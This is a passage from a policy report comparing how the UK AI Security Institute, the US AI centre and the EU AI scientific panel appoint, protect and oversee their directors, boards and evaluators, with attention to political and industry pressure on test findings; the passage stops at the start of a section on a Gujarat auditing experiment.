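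Beaumont's time at AISI shows how a loan can both protect a director and compromise him. An official with a senior job waiting elsewhere has less to fear from an angry minister, but he may also avoid offending the agency to which he expects to return. In the water-plant case, if an intelligence agency wanted the finding kept secret, an interim director on loan from that agency would face a conflict of interest. There is no evidence that this happened under Beaumont. His experience was also clearly valuable, since *Interim Director*, his official biography, credits him with leading an AI research laboratory and overseeing work on AI threats.

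#### Merit, fair and open competition

British law sets more rules than American law for appointing someone like de Zoete. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select new civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. This means they must advertise the job to the public, judge every candidate by the same standard, and choose the person who best meets the published requirements. A separate body, the Civil Service Commission, oversees the rule. Ministers may say what they want from a senior post and meet the shortlisted candidates, but a panel assesses the candidates.

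The rule protects the search for candidates and the choice between them, but it has wide exceptions. Departments can make temporary appointments without a full competition, usually for up to two years, and can borrow staff from other employers or bring back some former civil servants. The act also covers only people entering the civil service, so a department can move an existing civil servant to a new post without advertising it publicly.

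De Zoete's route to AISI shows why these limits matter. In March 2026 he joined the science department as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. The trade publication PublicTechnology asked whether the department had advertised the post or considered anyone else (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). The department would not answer, but said the appointment had complied with the recruitment rules. That may well be true, because an appointment under an exception also complies.

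De Zoete was already a civil servant by August, so the act would not have required an open competition before he moved to AISI. The government may have held one anyway. But the law allowed the government to take someone into an advisory post by a process outsiders could not examine and, five months later, put him in charge of the institute.

There were also good reasons to choose him. He had helped to set up AISI as Sunak's adviser on AI. He had also been a Conservative special adviser and the digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, so a Labour government is unlikely to have brought him back out of party loyalty. His ties to industry are a more serious concern. His task in March was to attract investment from technology companies, and he described himself as an investor in more than a hundred start-ups. If a developer promised data centres and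 wanted a gentle report, he would have to choose between his old task of attracting investment and his new job.

AISI may now have two leaders. UKTN listed Nate Burnikell as the new chief strategy officer, but the institute's page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) calls both men "Directors". This may only reflect rank, since "director" is also a civil service grade. Either way, Burnikell gives the institute some continuity. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the taskforce that became AISI and later ran the institute's research and evaluation teams.

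The institute needed that continuity because Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, stepped back a month after de Zoete arrived. She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The announcement described her qualifications but no selection process. Counting only changes of director can therefore understate how much an institute's leadership has changed.

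### Counting the departures

Economists who study central banks often use the turnover rate of governors as a sign of actual independence. The rate is the number of governors who left office divided by the number of years observed. A law may set an eight-year term, but that means little if governments keep replacing governors after two years.

The electoral cycle provides a simple benchmark for director turnover. A US presidential term lasts four years, so if an institute changes its head more than once every four years (0.25 times a year), its directors typically do not outlast the administration that chose them. British parliaments last up to five years, which gives a stricter benchmark of 0.2 times a year.

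The US centre has existed under named directors for about 34 months, from February 2024 to early December 2026, and AISI for about 37 months. The results depend on whom one counts:

| Departures counted | US centre | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| All named heads | 3 (Kelly, Burns, Fall), or 1.06 a year | 2 (Ilott, Beaumont), or 0.65 a year |
| Without Burns, if he never took office | 2, or 0.71 a year | 2, or 0.65 a year |
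| Without Burns or any temporary head, if Fall was one | 1, or 0.35 a year | 1, or 0.32 a year |

Every figure is above the benchmark, but the American centre's rate is much higher than AISI's only if Burns is counted. An unnamed director in 2025 would raise the American rate further. These figures are weak evidence because both bodies are so young. An institute that lost one director in its first three years would have a rate of 0.33. Studies of central banks can follow governors for decades, so one early retirement hardly affects the result.

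Turnover can also mislead because it treats every departure alike. Ilott left for a more senior job in the department that housed AISI, which does not look like a punishment and may have given the institute an ally higher up. Beaumont was an interim director who returned to his old employer. Low turnover can be just as misleading, since a director who never publishes anything unwelcome may keep her job for ten years.

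The share of time an institute has spent under a permanent director is more revealing here. If Fall's post was always temporary, as the Commerce official said, the US centre's only known permanent director was Kelly, who served for 12 of the 34 months. Counting Fall as permanent would raise this to 15. AISI had a permanent director for at least 23 of its 37 months. The official's account therefore improves the centre's record on turnover but suggests that its leadership has been weaker, because a temporary head is poorly placed to refuse a White House request or to promise developers that the centre will still keep their secrets next year.

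### Fixed terms

With a fixed term, the director knows how long she can expect to serve, and the term works best when it is longer than the government's. If Elizabeth Kelly had received a five-year term as director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024, it would have lasted until February 2029, a month after Trump's second term ends. She could have planned tests without wondering whether she would keep her job after the next election, and developers would have known who would be handling their models.

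The same example shows the main objection, because a five-year term would have required the president elected in 2024 to keep his predecessor's appointee for his whole time in office. How serious this is depends on what the director controls. The president has a strong claim to choose a director who sets AI policy, but much less need to choose one who only decides whether a test was sound and what it found, since he can still set the centre's priorities and decide what to do about its results.

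If the minister can renew the director's term, a director who wants a second term has most reason to please him in her last year, when a dispute over the water-plant finding could lead him not to reappoint her. A single, non-renewable term removes that incentive, though she may then start to think about her next employer.

Terms are also weaker than they look, because they bind the government only if another rule restricts dismissal. If a minister can dismiss the director at any time, a five-year term is just the longest she can serve. A term does not oblige her to stay, either. AI companies pay far more than governments, so even a fully protected director could leave after a year.

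### Dismissal only for cause

A for-cause rule gives the director protection that a term does not, because it allows dismissal only on stated grounds, such as misconduct, neglect of duty or inability to do the job. Disagreement with a finding would not qualify. The rule works partly by making the minister give a public reason, which can be challenged, in court if necessary.

This safeguard might not have helped in the American cases. A for-cause rule would not have covered Burns if he had not yet taken office. If he had, the government would have needed a better reason to remove him than his former employer, which the department presumably knew about when it chose him. But the Post reported that officials asked him to resign, and Kelly and Fall also resigned. A for-cause rule lets a director refuse to resign, but some would still rather leave quietly than fight the president in public.

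Even so, the right to refuse could have changed what happened. If the White House wanted Fall out, with that right in place it would have had to persuade him, find real misconduct or wait. Any of these would have taken time and might have produced a public explanation. Instead, the public has an unexplained resignation, an anonymous statement that the job was temporary and a congressman's letter that repeats reports of an ousting.

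The US Constitution limits Congress's power to protect a director from removal. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give for-cause protection to the single director of a powerful regulatory agency, because the president must be able to control officials who exercise executive power on his behalf. The Court distinguished that director from subordinate officials with narrow duties. On that reasoning, protection would be easier to defend for the head of a testing centre inside NIST, who reports to others and regulates nobody. It would be harder to defend under the Great American AI Act draft, which would give the director power over private auditors.

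Under British law, a civil servant has some protection against unfair dismissal but generally no right to stay in a particular post. The government could remove an awkward director of AISI by moving her to another equally senior job, and the transfer might look like Ilott's promotion. A useful rule would therefore have to cover transfers as well as dismissals. It could, for example, require the government to publish its reasons whenever a director leaves before her term ends without having asked to.

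### Legislative consent

Neither institute's director needs the approval of a legislature, but the director of NIST does. The Senate Commerce Committee questioned Raman, the nominee for that post, in March 2026. *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee* (Zhang, 2026) reports that senators pressed him about NIST's withholding of money for programmes that Congress had authorised. Such a hearing makes a candidate answer awkward questions in public. At a hearing on Burns, a senator could have asked how he would handle tests of Anthropic's models, and the White House would have had to explain any later change of mind.

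Senate consent does less to secure independence from the president. At his hearing, Raman pledged to deliver on the administration's AI Action Plan. Such a pledge is natural for a nominee, but it shows that the process tends to favour people who support the president's programme. When one party controls both the White House and the Senate, Senate consent may add little beyond requiring basic competence.

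The process can also leave a post empty for a long time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American government networks, lost its last confirmed director in January 2025. Senator Rick Scott of Florida opposed Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, and reportedly blocked him after the government cancelled a Coast Guard contract with a Florida shipyard, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir's LoSapio to Lead CISA*. The White House withdrew the nomination in April 2026 and did not nominate another candidate, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, until 9 November.

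The shipyard had nothing to do with Plankey's fitness to run a cyber agency. Another opponent, the Democratic senator Ron Wyden, had a reason closer to the agency's work. CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir's LoSapio to head CISA* reported that Wyden had blocked Plankey until CISA released a report on the security of telephone networks, and that he was still waiting for a public version in late October. A senator could likewise block a nominee to head an AI institute, either to make the institute publish a finding about a water plant or to win a data centre for his state. The institute would have no permanent director while he bargained.

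A British version might be quicker, because a single House of Commons committee could hold the hearing and vote. But the government's party usually has a majority on such committees, so they would rarely reject its choice. The committee's consent would be a stronger check if the government also needed it to dismiss the director. Members who had publicly declared someone qualified would find it embarrassing to approve her removal a few months later without a good explanation.

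### How acting directors get round the safeguards

A government can bypass all of these protections by appointing an acting director. An acting director has no fixed term, so the government can replace her at any time. It need not show cause, because everyone expects a temporary head to be replaced. It also avoids asking the legislature for consent, at least for a while.

Congress has tried to limit this practice in posts that require Senate approval. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally allows an acting official to serve for 210 days, but the limit is suspended while the Senate considers a nominee, and a new 210-day period begins if the nomination fails. At CISA, the White House withdrew Plankey's nomination on 27 April, so the new period would have ended around 23 November. CyberScoop noted that the acting director, Nick Andersen, was running out of time and that a new nomination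 could pause the deadline. Trump nominated LoSapio with about two weeks left. The limit put pressure on the president to nominate someone, but by then CISA had been without a confirmed director for almost two years.

The US centre lacks even that limit, because its director does not need Senate approval. If the 210-day limit had applied from Fall's resignation, Raman could serve as acting director only until mid-February 2027. Instead, he can continue for as long as the administration likes. H.R. 9363 would not necessarily change this, because requiring a qualified director does not by itself force the secretary to appoint one quickly.

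Raman heads both NIST and the centre, which creates a further weakness. A separate centre director could object if the head of NIST wanted to soften a finding, and the disagreement might reach the commerce secretary or Congress. Running a large standards agency also leaves Raman less time to read test results. However, the Senate has examined him for the NIST post, and he may carry more weight with the White House than a newly appointed centre director would.

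Britain has also relied on temporary heads. Ilott was promoted to an interim post, so for a time both the director of AISI and the official responsible for AI in its parent department held their jobs provisionally. The exception for temporary appointments lets a department fill an urgent vacancy before it has run a competition. This is sensible for a few months, but a leader who serves this way for a year lacks the standing that a competition would have given him.

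Institutes need someone to take over when a director falls ill or resigns, so banning acting heads would be impractical. A law could name the deputy director as the automatic successor, set a deadline for a permanent appointment and give the deputy the director's protection from dismissal until then. Automatic succession would also give ministers less reason to remove a director. A minister who forced her out over the water-plant finding could not choose her immediate replacement, and the deputy who took over would probably have worked on the same tests.

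## Boards that govern and boards that advise

Legal protection for a director and her deputy does not settle who chooses the next director. In many public bodies a governing board does, but neither AISI nor the US centre appears to have a board that can choose or dismiss the director, set the budget or refuse a minister's request. The boards around them only advise, and ministers can close those boards.

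### Who holds the powers now

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate, which in Whitehall means a section of a department under a director. Its lines of authority go back to the taskforce it grew out of. According to the taskforce's first progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), ministers answered to Parliament for its work. The science department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, was responsible for the taskforce's spending, under the usual Treasury controls. The taskforce's chair reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary. The report also announced an advisory board but did not include it in these lines of authority.

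The move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 put different ministers in charge but does not seem to have added a board. In late November, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote directly to the prime minister about the growing risks from AI. He then asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. AISI's directors evidently have good access to the prime minister, but if he had preferred to keep the letter private, they would have had no board to support them.

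In the United States, the Commerce Department did not need a board's vote to replace Burns or Fall, and Congress sets the centre's budget. In the European Union, the Commission appoints the head of the AI Office. The AI Act creates a European AI Board, on which each member state has one representative with a three-year term, renewable once. It also creates an advisory forum for companies, researchers and civil society, and a scientific panel of independent experts. None of these bodies can dismiss the head of the office.

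Some institutes are hosted by organisations with governing boards. In France, Inria has a board, but the state appoints its chief executive. In Singapore, a minister appoints the board of the Infocomm Media Development Authority. These boards are responsible for large organisations in which AI testing is a small programme, so they could cut it to protect the rest of the organisation.

### AISI's advisory board

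Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had chaired the taskforce since June, announced the advisory board's first seven members in September 2023. Three worked in national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was one of the prime minister's two representatives for the Bletchley Park summit and chaired ARIA, a state agency that funds research.

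Four of the seven therefore worked for the government or held government appointments. They could tell the institute a great deal about security, but they were poorly placed to defend it against ministers. Keast-Butler might also have shared an intelligence agency's interest in keeping the water-plant finding secret.

None of the seven worked for a leading developer at the time, though Christiano had once led a team at OpenAI. He had also co-founded the research centre behind ARC Evals, a group that had tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic. The taskforce announced his appointment and its partnership with ARC Evals in the same report. This overlap mattered less on an advisory board than it would have on one that approved contracts.

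Neither Hogarth's report nor the news story by UKTN (2023) explained who had chosen the board's members or how long they would serve. In November 2023 the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that the board would advise the institute. The following year the AI Security Institute thanked the board's members for their support. It is unclear whether the board still meets. The institute does not appear to have published the board's terms of reference or any minutes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the members ever objected to anything.

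The sensitivity of the work does not fully explain this silence. The Ministry of Defence has had an advisory panel on AI ethics since 2021 and publishes its terms of reference, membership and minutes. That panel also has no power to make decisions, and one of the ministry's top officials chairs it. A newer panel advises the Government Digital Service (GDS) on responsible AI. According to GDS, it has an independent chair and 14 outside members, and first met in March 2026. Ministers attend its meetings, which lets members challenge them in person but might lead some members to soften their criticism.

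#### How ministers close an advisory board

Two older British boards disappeared in the year AISI's board was set up. One was the AI Council, a group of outside experts that had advised the government since 2019. At its last meeting, in June 2023, officials described plans to take advice more flexibly and from a wider range of people, according to the minutes (AI Council, 2023).

The second board advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit on the responsible use of data. It closed on 9 September 2023, two days after Hogarth announced his new board. The closed board's interim chair, Neil Lawrence, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that nobody had discussed the closure with him beforehand. Another member pointed out that the board had kept minutes and worked openly.

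An advisory board can embarrass a minister only while it exists and its advice is public. Ministers were able, without a vote, to replace a board that published minutes with one that apparently did not. They may have had sensible reasons for both closures, since a government does not need several overlapping groups of AI advisers.

### AISI's chair

Hogarth's authority came from ministers, although the title of chair suggests a governing board. The science department (DSIT) describes him as a direct appointee of the science secretary in its register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024). Ministers can make direct appointments without an open competition, and the independent commissioner who oversees most public appointments does not regulate direct ones.

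Hogarth's first term lasted 18 months. A Conservative government had appointed him, and a Labour government then kept him on for about another year, which suggests that neither party treated the post as a political reward. The last term in DSIT's register ended on 9 December 2025, but the department had not updated the register since February of that year, so it does not show whether ministers reappointed him. He had also agreed to sell some of his AI investments.

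In practice the first chair, Hogarth, did more than advise. He wrote in 2023 that "we've brought in" Ilott as director and thanked the prime minister for releasing Ilott from Downing Street. Hogarth seems to have had a say in choosing the director, but there is no sign that he could have dismissed one without the government's agreement. Hogarth's short terms also gave ministers regular opportunities to replace him.

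Jade Leung's new post as vice-chair also seems to be advisory. The Cabinet Office said she would provide strategic advice, but it mentioned no fixed term or power over the director, and it did not name the chair. As a former chief technology officer, she would be advising on a testing programme she helped build. That makes her advice better informed, but a governing board would normally want some members without that attachment.

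Advisers can also continue to rely on ministers after their board has ended. Murray's parliamentary answer, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), listed two of the 2023 advisers among the department's direct appointees. Clifford was advising the prime minister on opportunities in AI for one day a week, and Bengio was chairing an international report on AI safety for 26 days a year. Bengio has a Turing Award and a university chair, so he has little need for a minister's favour. A less eminent adviser who hoped for a similar post might hesitate to complain about an altered finding.

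### The American consortium and committees

In February 2024 the commerce secretary announced a consortium around the US institute, with more than 200 members from companies, universities, advocacy groups and public bodies. Organisations applied to join, and most had to sign a research agreement with NIST, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. NIST organised the members into five working groups:

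- risk management for generative AI
- synthetic content, such as fake images
- tests of what models can do
- red-teaming
- safety and security

Developers know a lot about how their models fail, so a company could help develop the kinds of test that the institute might later run on its models. But the company would have the same reason to favour easy tests as the members of an industry-led body.

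The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a separate group of experts that advised the president, recognised part of this problem early. NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) welcomed the consortium but recommended that the institute itself lead the core research, and that volunteers alone should not lead sensitive work. The committee also thought the institute would need funding for full-time researchers and computing. An institute without its own experts might have to accept the consortium's methods because it could not develop better ones.

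| Body | Selection | Term | Minutes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's advisory board | Announced by the chair; unclear who chose them | None published | None apparently published | Advice |
| AISI's chair | Appointed directly by the science secretary | 18 months, then about a year | Not applicable | Influence, but no known power to dismiss the director |
| US consortium | Organisations applied to NIST | Depends on the research agreement | Probably no general duty to publish | Joint research |
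| National AI advisory committee | Appointed by the commerce secretary | Three years | Open to the public under federal law | Recommendations to the president |

#### What advisory committee law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups with outside members that a federal agency sets up or uses to obtain collective advice. The agency must give the committee a charter, balance its membership among different points of view, and guard against improper influence by special interests or by whoever appointed the members. Meetings are generally open to the public and announced in advance, and the committee must keep minutes that the public can inspect. The agency can close a meeting for certain reasons, such as to discuss classified information.

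The act does not cover a committee made up only of permanent federal employees, or a meeting at which an agency asks outsiders only for their individual opinions. NIST could reasonably treat the consortium as a research partnership outside the act, because its members agree to do technical work with the agency. That argument would be weaker if a working group voted on a recommendation and sent it to the centre's director.

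Where it applies, the act would help outsiders follow a dispute. If a committee told the director that ten attempts were too few to test an attack on a water plant, a journalist could probably find out. But the act does not require the director to run more attempts, and it does not protect committee members from dismissal.

A July 2026 draft bill from the U.S. Senate (2026), which Senator Mark Warner published on his website, would require the commerce secretary to set up another board at NIST, the "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board", within 90 days. The head of NIST would select at least one of its members. Raman currently holds that post and also runs the centre, so he would be choosing someone who might have to judge Raman's work.

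### What a governing board would add

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, is a helpful model for AI safety institutes without regulatory powers because it has none either. It establishes what caused a crash and recommends changes, and other agencies decide whether to make them. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because investigators sometimes had to criticise the department's own agencies.

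Five members run the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The president appoints them with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They serve staggered five-year terms, and the law allows the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. When the NTSB sends a budget request to the White House, it must send Congress a copy at the same time, so the president cannot cut the request before legislators see it.

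Staggered terms delay political control. If one term on a five-member board ends each year and nobody leaves early, a new president will not have chosen a majority of the members until his third year. In the water-plant case, a minister who wanted to dismiss the director would have to persuade three members, and at least two members would not belong to his party. By contrast, the Commerce Department replaced Burns within days.

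The party limit does less to protect an institute from developers. Politicians in both parties may want the data centres that a developer has promised, and two members from different parties could both own its shares. An AI institute would also need to limit members with financial ties to the companies it tests. Staggered terms would not help much either if a president could remove all the members on his first day. The members would therefore need the same protection against dismissal as a single director, and that protection would face the same constitutional doubts.

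The NTSB also differs in that its members vote on the cause of an accident, often a year or more after it happened. An AI institute may have three weeks to reach its findings, and five board members bargaining over the wording of a technical result could weaken it as much as a nervous director would. It would be better for the board to appoint and dismiss the director and leave the findings to her and her staff.

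### Boards that investigate after the event

The Cyber Safety Review Board shows how easily the executive can remove an investigating board that lacks this protection. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 to study major cyber incidents, with members from government and industry. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members while they were examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed hacking campaign. Four Democratic senators later asked the department to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

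DHS itself had asked Congress two years earlier to establish the board in law. Its proposal, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have given outside members two-year terms, renewable for up to two more years, and required them to serve in a personal capacity. But the secretary would have appointed them "as appropriate", which might have let a hostile secretary leave their seats empty.

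Two bills from autumn 2026 would create similar boards for incidents that involve AI. On 18 November Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board would identify the causes of major incidents and recommend improvements. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it could not regulate anyone or assign legal liability, and the bill would set rules on its membership, conflicts of interest and access to information. The board would also have to publish its criteria for choosing cases and could open one only after a majority vote of its members, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

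The majority vote would make it harder for one member to start a politically motivated inquiry. It would also let a majority block an inquiry that the government feared, so the board's independence depends heavily on who appoints its members and who can remove them. Neither publication reported what the bill says about appointment or removal. Placing the board inside CISA is another weakness, because it might have to investigate the agency's own mistakes. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation because of this kind of conflict.

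In September, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an independent board closer to the NTSB. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board could compel witnesses to give evidence and would have to publish its findings. It would also accept anonymous reports of near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. This might encourage engineers to report problems that their company preferred to hide.

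Neither board would govern the US centre, but an investigating board could help protect it. Suppose a minister suppressed the water-plant finding and hackers later used the same model to attack a real plant. An investigator with the power to demand documents could find the evaluators' first draft and ask who had changed it. A minister who expected this might leave the draft unchanged. The deterrent would be weaker under the ROOT CAUSE Act if officials could withhold the draft, and weaker still for a finding that never led to an incident.

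### Speed, industry seats and answering to parliament

A governing board could slow down an institute that has to keep up with AI companies. A board that met every three months might not have met at all before the British taskforce published its first progress report. This is a good reason to keep a board out of individual tests and ordinary recruitment, but it could appoint a director every few years and approve a yearly budget without meeting often. Parliament had already given a board to ARIA, the agency that Clifford chaired, although the government designed it to fund ambitious research with little bureaucracy.

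Industry might also ask for seats, with the respectable argument that few people understand advanced models as well as those who build them. The board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. American law could even encourage such appointments to advisory committees, because an agency might think that a balanced membership had to include developers. This is acceptable when members only give advice, but on a board that could dismiss the director, a developer's employee would have power over the person testing that developer's model.

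A law could keep current employees and shareholders of developers off the governing board and let them contribute through a consortium. The exclusion would rule out some excellent candidates. But the board's main task would be to judge whether the director was competent and honest, and a doctor or a retired judge could do that with some technical advice.

The objection about parliament is harder to answer in Britain, where ministers are supposed to answer for everything their departments do. If a board chose a director who then wasted public money, the minister could blame the board, and the board could reply that nobody had elected it. Yet the present arrangement does not always make AISI easy to question. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair,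 Byrne (2026), complained to de Zoete in September that AISI had not confirmed the request for almost two months and had then offered a date when members would be away. AISI had also been quiet about its leadership in 2025, when it confirmed Beaumont's appointment only after Transformer asked about it.

A statute could specify who is accountable for what, although a board would not have made AISI reply to its letters sooner. Under such a statute, the minister would answer for the institute's priorities and total funding, the director for the quality of its tests, and the board's chair for the director's appointment or dismissal. If a director left suddenly after an unwelcome finding, a committee would know to summon the chair, who could not reply that staffing was a matter for the minister.

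## Choosing the evaluators

Even a well-chosen director depends on the people who run the tests. In the water-plant case, the director would have nothing to report if her evaluators had tried the attack only ten times and seen it fail. An institute can employ evaluators as staff, pay outside organisations through contracts or grants, or use an appointed panel of experts. Each arrangement exposes them to different pressures:

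| | Staff scientist | Contractor or grant holder | Expert panel member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The institute, under civil service rules | The institute, under procurement or grant rules | A minister or, in the EU, the Commission |
| Pay | Government salary | Fee or grant for a project | Often expenses only, or a fee for each task |
| How it ends | Resignation, or dismissal under employment law | The contract expires or the government cancels it | The term ends, or the panel's rules allow dismissal |
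| Likely source of pressure | Managers and future employers | Whoever might award the next contract | Whoever decides on reappointment |

### Staff scientists

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express. The rule on merit and open competition normally applies to those who join as new civil servants. Staff below the most senior level can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there, which suggests that they care about the work, though some may later want the higher pay.

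A salary gives an evaluator some protection because it stays the same whether a model passes or fails. But a manager who disliked her water-plant result could still move her to another project, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

The US centre's $10 million a year would pay about 50 people at AISI's top rate, leaving nothing for computing. New federal employees are usually on probation for their first year or two, when an agency can dismiss them with little process. An institute that has just hired a large team will therefore have many evaluators who are easy to remove.

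### Contractors and grant holders

Contractors can supply expertise an institute needs only occasionally. AISI could hardly employ a full-time specialist in every kind of industrial control system, but it could hire one for a month to help design the water-plant test. A grant holder usually has more freedom than a contractor, because grants tend to support research the applicant proposed. Both may still hope for more money from the institute, which can decline to fund them again without accusing them of anything. American federal contracts generally let the government cancel for its own convenience.

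Procurement law makes part of the selection public. British departments must generally advertise larger contracts, explain how they will judge bids and name the winner, and American agencies have similar duties. Both countries allow exceptions for secret work, which could cover some tests involving weapons. Contract notices also need not show which model a contractor will test, or whether the model's developer is also a customer of the contractor.

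ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic before it became the British taskforce's partner. That work gave it experience that few others had, but also a reason to stay on good terms with both companies, which matters for its independence. An institute could ask every bidder to list its income from developers, and could publish the winner's answer with the award.

### The European scientific panel

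The European Union has unusually detailed rules for choosing outside experts. Article 68 of the AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and national authorities, chiefly on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works.

The EU's scientific panel on AI can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They apply through a public call, and the Commission appoints them. It must consult the member states' representatives on the AI Board about the number of experts, but need not consult them about whom to appoint. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries.

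The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked applicants for a record of scientific impact and a PhD or equivalent experience. They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as model testing, offensive cyber risks or measuring the computing power used in training.

During their term, members may not work for or have a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Applicants had to declare jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and research support from interested organisations over the previous five years, and any relevant interests of their close family. The Commission publishes the successful candidates' declarations.

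The declaration form covers support for the applicant's research organisation, but the ban refers only to the expert's own employment and contracts. A researcher whose laboratory took a developer's money might therefore have to disclose the funding without losing her place.

The regulation allows the Commission to remove members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. The call adds a vaguer ground, for members "no longer capable of contributing effectively" to the panel's discussions. Neither text makes an unwelcome opinion a reason for dismissal, so members are formally more secure than the director of the US centre, although the Commission can decline to renew a critic's term.

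The Commission also controls much of the panel's daily work, so the rules protect the panel better from developers than from the Commission. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly provide the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. For most tasks, the Commission chooses which members do the work, after consulting the chair. Apart from travel and similar expenses, members receive pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested. They can start preparing a warning on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no pay for this.

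#### Alerts and evaluations

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can do this if it suspects either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or that the model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for its developer. The alert must state the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

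A majority of members must approve an alert, which means 31 when all 60 seats are filled. Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request safety measures from the developer. It can also close the alert without acting, and the regulation does not require it to explain why.

If at least a third of the panel's members agree, it can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer. The AI Office must give reasons if it refuses such a request. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the member leading the task and the contributors, normally two, may see them. In the water-plant case, 31 members might have to vote for an alert when only three of them had read the developer's test results. The other 28 would have to trust their colleagues' account, so the choice of those three is especially important.

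*Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, allows the AI Office to test a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether a developer is complying when documents are not enough to establish this. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests, from the panel or elsewhere, as long as they meet the Act's criteria for panel members. It can request access to the model, including its source code. The procedure for choosing these evaluators is left to further rules. If the Commission picks a panel member, it must check whether the job could bias her current panel work and, if so, reassign that panel work.

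These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which drew on reporting by Politico. The AI Office unit that oversees the most advanced models had only 37 officials, had struggled to recruit, and had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Outside experts may have considerable influence because the unit has few people of its own who could repeat their work.

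#### The members and their first months

The European Commission opened applications for the scientific panel on 16 June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes them as experienced in areas such as advanced AI, engineering and technical auditing.

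According to the European Commission, most of the members work at universities, and the others come from public bodies, independent research and civil society. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio, one of the British taskforce's first advisers, is also a member. Eleven of the 60 are from outside the EU and its three partner countries, one fewer than the rules allow. This gives the panel expertise from abroad, but most places still go to Europeans, who might not always be the strongest candidates in a small field.

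On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of models. Members also discussed how well people can monitor models and the prospect of self-improving AI systems. The Commission's account of the panel's work, updated on 5 November, mentions no qualified alerts. The panel was then only five months old, so this is weak evidence of whether members would be willing to issue one.

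One panel member may have a second role. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that the member, Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, had become Lead Scientific Adviser. If that post is inside the AI Office, he would advise the body that receives the panel's alerts and also vote on whether to send them. The Act forbids panel members to take instructions from anyone, which would be hard to reconcile with a job in the office.

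### The Gujarat experiment

The European rules are based on the assumption that the way a government chooses and pays experts affects what they report. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar idea on environmental auditors. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

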